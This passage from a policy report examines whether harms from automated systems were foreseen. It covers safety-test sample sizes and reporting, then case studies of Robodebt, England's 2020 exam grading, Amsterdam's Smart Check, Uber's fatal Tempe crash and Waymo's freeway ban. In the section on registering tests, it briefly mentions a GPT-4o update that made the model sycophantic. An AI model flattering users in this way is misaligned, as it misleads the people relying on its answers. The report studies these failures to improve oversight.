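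The arrangement would also include better reporting. Kaur examined nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm rate with both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. Even that one was hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model had given a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts. But it had collected five answers to each prompt, and it did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. That number matters more to the public, because each user sees a single answer rather than an average over five.

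The largest burden is the number of tests. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. To show that a model fails at half the unacceptable rate, the company would need 915 clean tests if that rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. At two minutes per test, checking the larger set by hand would take about 3,070 hours for a single type of harm. Software can check faster, but somebody must then measure how often it is wrong. For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends that companies stop enlarging their test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

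Paperwork is a smaller burden. Kaur's form has 22 entries for each harm, and Kaur says laboratories already have the data to fill them in when they run the tests. That seems optimistic, since one entry is how often the method detects a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur also finds that almost nobody reports this rate. Secrecy is another problem. If a company publishes its prompts, they may end up in the next model's training data, so an independent body would have to hold them.

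Registration could also lock in the wrong scope. If OpenAI had registered its tests for the April 2025 update, it would probably have listed the harms it was already tracking, which did not include sycophancy, and the update might have passed every test. Registration would have helped only if someone outside the team had read the list in time to ask why sycophancy was missing, when OpenAI had named it as a fault two years earlier. A funder can ask for such a list with the proposal and send it to a few critical readers before the team spends any money.

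The plan also needs a rule for worries that nobody listed. For example, a company could promise to delay a release by a week if three of its ten testers feel that something is wrong, even if they can't explain what. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If its testers had raised a false alarm every time, the rule would have delayed its releases by five weeks in total.

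## Inquiries into public systems and self-driving cars

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google each chose what to publish about their own failures. Investigators with legal powers can obtain the memos, emails and recordings that a company would leave out, and journalists can sometimes get them through public records requests. In a few cases, both the early documents and the later findings are public, so we can check whether people failed to foresee a harm or failed to act on a warning. They failed to act if they had the power to change the project and received a warning in time that was specific enough to use.

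### Robodebt

In 2014, officials at Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, planned an automated way to recover overpayments. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, applied a fixed rule and had no learned model, so anyone who read the proposal could work out exactly what the system would do.

People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had figures for the whole year. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the system spread a person's annual pay evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported their income, and billed those who couldn't.

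A shop worker might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in total, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The rule assigns the worker $1,000 of income for every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits. The worker then has to disprove $13,000 of income, perhaps with payslips from years ago, because the scheme went back to 2010.

Officials noticed the problem before anyone built the system. In October 2014, DHS described its idea to the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, DSS sought legal advice and learned in November that averaging income "did not accord with legislation". The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a November email in which David Mason,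 an acting director at DSS, called the plan "flawed" because the law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight. Another DSS manager said in January 2015 that the law would have to change. A DHS director also had reservations but felt under time pressure to advance the proposal.

These forecasts met the standard for a hit. Mason named the mechanism, which directly implies that the victims would be people whose earnings rose and fell during the year.

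In February 2015, DHS asked Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, for permission to develop the plan. It put the savings at $1.2 billion and passed on DSS advice that "legislative change would also be needed", according to James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*. Morrison agreed eight days later. In March the plan went to the cabinet committee on spending as one of 51 social services proposals, and the committee approved it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the March proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle.

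The scheme began later that year, and by the end of 2016 it had attracted public criticism for inaccurate debts. The Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman by claiming that DHS had changed the plan after the 2014 advice. The officials had also withheld the instructions given to the lawyers, which would have shown that the advice concerned essentially the same plan.

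In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law. The scheme ended shortly afterwards, and the government then cancelled the debts and promised to repay the money. The broadcaster SBS reports that the scheme had taken more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people.

A researcher who scored the 2014 legal advice in mid-2017 would probably have relied on the Ombudsman and recorded a false alarm. The episode also shows why an auditor needs the project description that the forecaster was given. Without it, a project's backers can claim that a warning was about an earlier version.

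The two departments clearly foresaw the problem with Robodebt and set it aside. How far ministers share the blame is less clear. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found in March 2026 that one official had intentionally misled DSS in 2015 and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Morrison's *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings* quotes the NACC's reasoning that ministers were expected to rely on their departments, which had failed to tell them that the law had to change.

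Morrison had learned about the legal problem from the February request. But the request also said that the departments were working on the proposal together, so when the March papers didn't mention the problem, a minister could have assumed that they had solved it. The other committee members had even less information and didn't know about this hazard, although others did.

Three of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address this gap. Under them, every new policy proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on that question, and say whether the government's own solicitor has reviewed and agreed with the advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process. These rules should make it much harder for a project's backers to drop an inconvenient warning, but they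 still depend on the backers describing the project honestly, because a lawyer can't object to a method such as averaging if nobody mentions it.

### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, asked teachers to estimate a grade for each pupil and to rank the pupils in each subject. It then adjusted the grades with a statistical model based largely on each school's results in previous years. The teachers' rankings determined which pupil got which grade.

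Most of the early warnings concerned discrimination between groups. The Equality and Human Rights Commission warned Ofqual that teachers' predictions could disadvantage disabled pupils and pupils from some ethnic minorities. Ofqual also studied the model's effects on groups. Its *Equalities impact assessment appeals consultation* (2020) examined what would happen to a school's grades if the make-up of its pupils changed from one year to the next.

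On this question, the model seems to have done fairly well. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* reports that the model's grades would have been closer to the usual patterns between groups than the grades pupils finally received. The dispute about poorer pupils was partly about which grades to count. The adjustments reduced poorer pupils' share of grades C and above by more than other pupils', but reduced their share of the top two grades by less.

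Much of the anger was about individuals. If nobody at a school had earned the top grade in physics for several years, the model made it very hard for an outstanding pupil there to get one. If 1,000 pupils, spread evenly across sexes, ethnic groups and income levels, got the wrong grade this way, an equality analysis would show no difference between the groups.

Ofqual knew about this problem. A week before the A-level results, it wrote in *Fairness in awarding* (2020) that a model "can never know how an individual student might have performed". The article also discussed able pupils at schools with weaker past results. Ofqual thought the best remedy was for the school to review its results and appeal if necessary. But the school could appeal only after the results came out, when universities were already filling their places.

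Past results are a poor guide for a small class. If a quarter of pupils typically get an A, a class of four will have no As in about 32% of years purely by chance, while a group of 100 will usually have between 16 and 34. Ofqual therefore gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes, on a sliding scale.

This made statistical sense, but teachers had graded generously. The model lowered about 39% of their A-level grades, mostly in larger classes, while pupils in small classes kept more of their teachers' generous grades. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 2 points at state comprehensives. As with Google's changes to Gemini, a remedy for one kind of unfairness had created another. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* later found signs that teachers had also been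 slightly more generous to small groups than to large ones.

Four days after the A-level results came out, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model's grades. Pupils received their teacher's grade, or the model's if it was higher.

Ofqual foresaw the errors for individual pupils and mostly set them aside. That doesn't make its decision unreasonable, because any method of grading pupils who hadn't sat an exam would have got some of them wrong. The remedy was the weak point, because Ofqual could have asked schools in July to identify their exceptional pupils and had someone check those cases before releasing any grades. The advantage for private schools fits better under "foreseen in kind but not in mechanism or scale", since Ofqual had intended to treat small classes differently but doesn't seem to have expected the size of the effect or the reaction to it.

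### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid this kind of mistake when it wanted software to pick out welfare applications for further investigation. The city knew that similar systems elsewhere had discriminated. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two of them. Rotterdam had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

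Amsterdam did both kinds of check and published a description of its model, Smart Check, in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The model had learned from past applications and used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. A city employee would check the applications the model flagged. In the entry, the city reported an analysis of bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality, and said it would decide after a pilot whether the new method was better for its residents.

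The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits. The council opposed the system, but the city went ahead with the pilot. A bias test can't settle such an objection if people think the city shouldn't score applicants at all. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the developers also struggled to explain the project in terms residents could understand.

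Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and data from the pilot. The first version had shown bias in testing, so the city revised it. The revised model was still biased when it assessed real applications, including against women, according to a summary of the investigation on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city followed the recommended practices, spent a lot of time and money, and found in the pilot that the system was neither fair nor effective.

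The same model can pass a bias test on old records and fail it on new applicants. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of men, 5% of women without children and 15% of single mothers. If half of the women in the old records are single mothers, the error rate for women is also 10%, and the model looks fair. If single mothers make up 80% of the women who apply during the pilot, the rate for women rises to 13%. A team could find this weakness earlier by testing smaller groups, but it would have to guess which ones mattered.

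A pilot, especially a small one, can also miss bias. If the model wrongly flagged 48 of 400 women and 32 of 400 men, the error rates would be 12% and 8%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 6% of the time. The city would have to decide whether to stop a project on evidence a statistician might call inconclusive.

The alderman responsible in Amsterdam decided against continuing the project. Two parties on the city council asked for a technical session on how the model worked and what the evaluation had found, and in April 2024 the council members agreed to end the project.

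This case belongs under "foreseen and reduced". The city expected bias, looked for it, limited the number of people exposed and withdrew the system when the bias remained. Its forecast was still incomplete, because tests before the pilot had suggested the revised model was good enough to try on real applicants. Some of those applicants may have faced investigations they wouldn't otherwise have had.

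The pilot gave the city evidence that it could not have got from its Participation Council or the earlier tests. Critics could still fairly argue that the city would have saved years of work by heeding the council's objection. But if the pilot had shown that the system was fair and accurate, people who cared only about bias might now consider that objection a false alarm.

### The crash in Tempe

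Uber was also running a trial when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what the software did:

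| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
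| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path by comparing its positions over time. Whenever it reclassified Herzberg, it ignored her earlier positions. It also assumed a goal for most kinds of object, such as a vehicle following its lane, but it did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crossing was trying to cross. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently recognized her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

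The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid hitting Herzberg. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the crash entirely. The test car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. On a rough calculation, it would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour if it had braked at the software's maximum rate from 1.2 seconds before impact.

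Uber was relying on the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's inadequate safety practices contributed. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

Uber clearly expected people to cross the road outside crosswalks, and in effect it left its operators to deal with that hazard. It trained them on a closed course with motorized dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers. The company's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

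Uber also knew that operators sometimes used their phones. Each car had a camera facing the operator, and although supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Nine lost their jobs and the other nine received more training. Yet in the autumn of 2017, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which let it run more cars.

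The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber could defend each of these decisions separately, but together they removed most of the protection. Suppose the software misses one jaywalker in 100 and the operator looks away a third of the time, roughly as in Tempe. Both then fail in one encounter in 300. With a second, equally inattentive operator and a braking system that fails to prevent the crash in three cases out of 20, all four fail in one encounter in 6,000. The real gain would be smaller, because darkness, for example, can make several protections fail at once.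 Uber had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager, so working out the combined effect was nobody's main job. STPA analysts look for this kind of interaction.

After the crash, Uber found ways to fix most of these faults. It changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's braking could stay on, put two people in each car again and made the software allow for jaywalkers. In a simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 began to brake more than four seconds before impact. This result is weak evidence about other crashes, because the engineers had already studied this one, but it suggests that the hazard was fixable.

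The crash belongs mainly under "foreseen and set aside", even though nobody had predicted the sequence of classifications in the table. The NTSB described jaywalking as a risk that Uber should have anticipated, and the company's own training shows that it had.

No regulator had required Uber to write down its hazards. Arizona let companies test cars with an operator inside without applying first. The federal government invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16, while California alone had given testing permits to 62 developers. The NTSB recommended that the government require the assessments and evaluate them. It also urged Arizona to require a plan for crashes and inattentive operators before allowing any testing. A team could write most of such a plan before its car had been driven.

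### Waymo's average and its missed situation

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a far better record. In November 2026 Fortune reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. According to that analysis, Waymo's cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

In the same month, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes another incident, in which a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the construction site.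 The company, which had offered freeway rides in five areas, also suspended them in its other markets, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The safety figure and the ban are compatible. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a freeway closure, and Waymo's cars have injury crashes there at ten times the average human rate. If they have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers everywhere else, the overall reduction is still 81.9%. An average over hundreds of millions of miles can therefore be accurate and give almost no information about the danger to a road crew.

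The construction incident would not have changed the figure, because it injured nobody. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles probably came from slower streets. A forecast for a new setting needs evidence from that setting, even if the system has done very well elsewhere.

Waymo had foreseen this type of hazard in a 2017 safety report, which listed responding to work zones and to police directing traffic among the skills its cars would need. It also had more recent warnings. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in California. The state's motor vehicle department said that the incursions into construction zones had continued despite corrective measures.

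Waymo had acted, but its remedy didn't work well enough. On the evidence so far, the case fits best under "foreseen in kind but not in mechanism or scale", although it involved near misses rather than harm. This classification could change, because public accounts don't explain why the cars entered the closure. If engineers knew the remedy would fail and Waymo kept the cars on freeways anyway, the hazard was foreseen and set aside.

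The ban also makes the regulator's forecast hard to check. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and removed them from freeways, so nobody can know how soon they would have hurt someone.

### Counting the cases

| Case | What people had written or planned before the harm | What happened | Best-fitting outcome | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice that averaging broke the law | Wrong debts for hundreds of thousands of people | Foreseen and set aside | To act |
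| 2020 exam grades | A statement that the model could not judge individuals | Wrong grades, then withdrawal within days | Mostly foreseen and set aside | To act |
| Smart Check | Bias tests and a plan to decide after a pilot | Bias in the pilot, then cancellation | Foreseen and reduced | Neither |
| Tempe crash | Operator training for jaywalkers and a ban on phones | A pedestrian's death | Mostly foreseen and set aside | To act |
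| Waymo on freeways | Work zones on a list of required skills | Repeated entry into closures, then a ban | Foreseen in kind but not in mechanism or scale | To foresee, in part |

In all five cases, someone is on record as having foreseen the hazard. Three of the cases were mainly failures to act, and one was partly a failure of foresight. In Amsterdam, the city's forecast and trial did most of what they were meant to do.

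The two kinds of failure overlap, because some warnings are easier to ignore than others. In the quoted email, Mason explained why averaging was unlawful but did not estimate how many people would get a false debt. If the March proposal had included a figure such as 400,000, the committee might have asked more questions. The experts who felt that GPT-4o was "slightly off" had an even weaker case to make to their managers. So a more precise forecast can help even when the main problem is that nobody wants to hear it.

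These five cases are not enough to estimate what share of AI harms come from a failure to act. The harm came from a failure to act in three of them, but even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 15% to 95%. They are also far from random, because each was notorious enough to attract investigators or reporters and its early documents survived.

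That selection favours failures to act, because an ignored warning causes a scandal and leaves a memo for an inquiry to find. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmful projects, 200 had ignored a warning and 800 had received none. If one in ten of the first group leads to a public inquiry but only one in 100 of the second, there will be 20 inquiries into ignored warnings and 8 into harms that nobody had predicted. Failures to act would then make up 71% of the inquiries but only 20% of the harmful projects.
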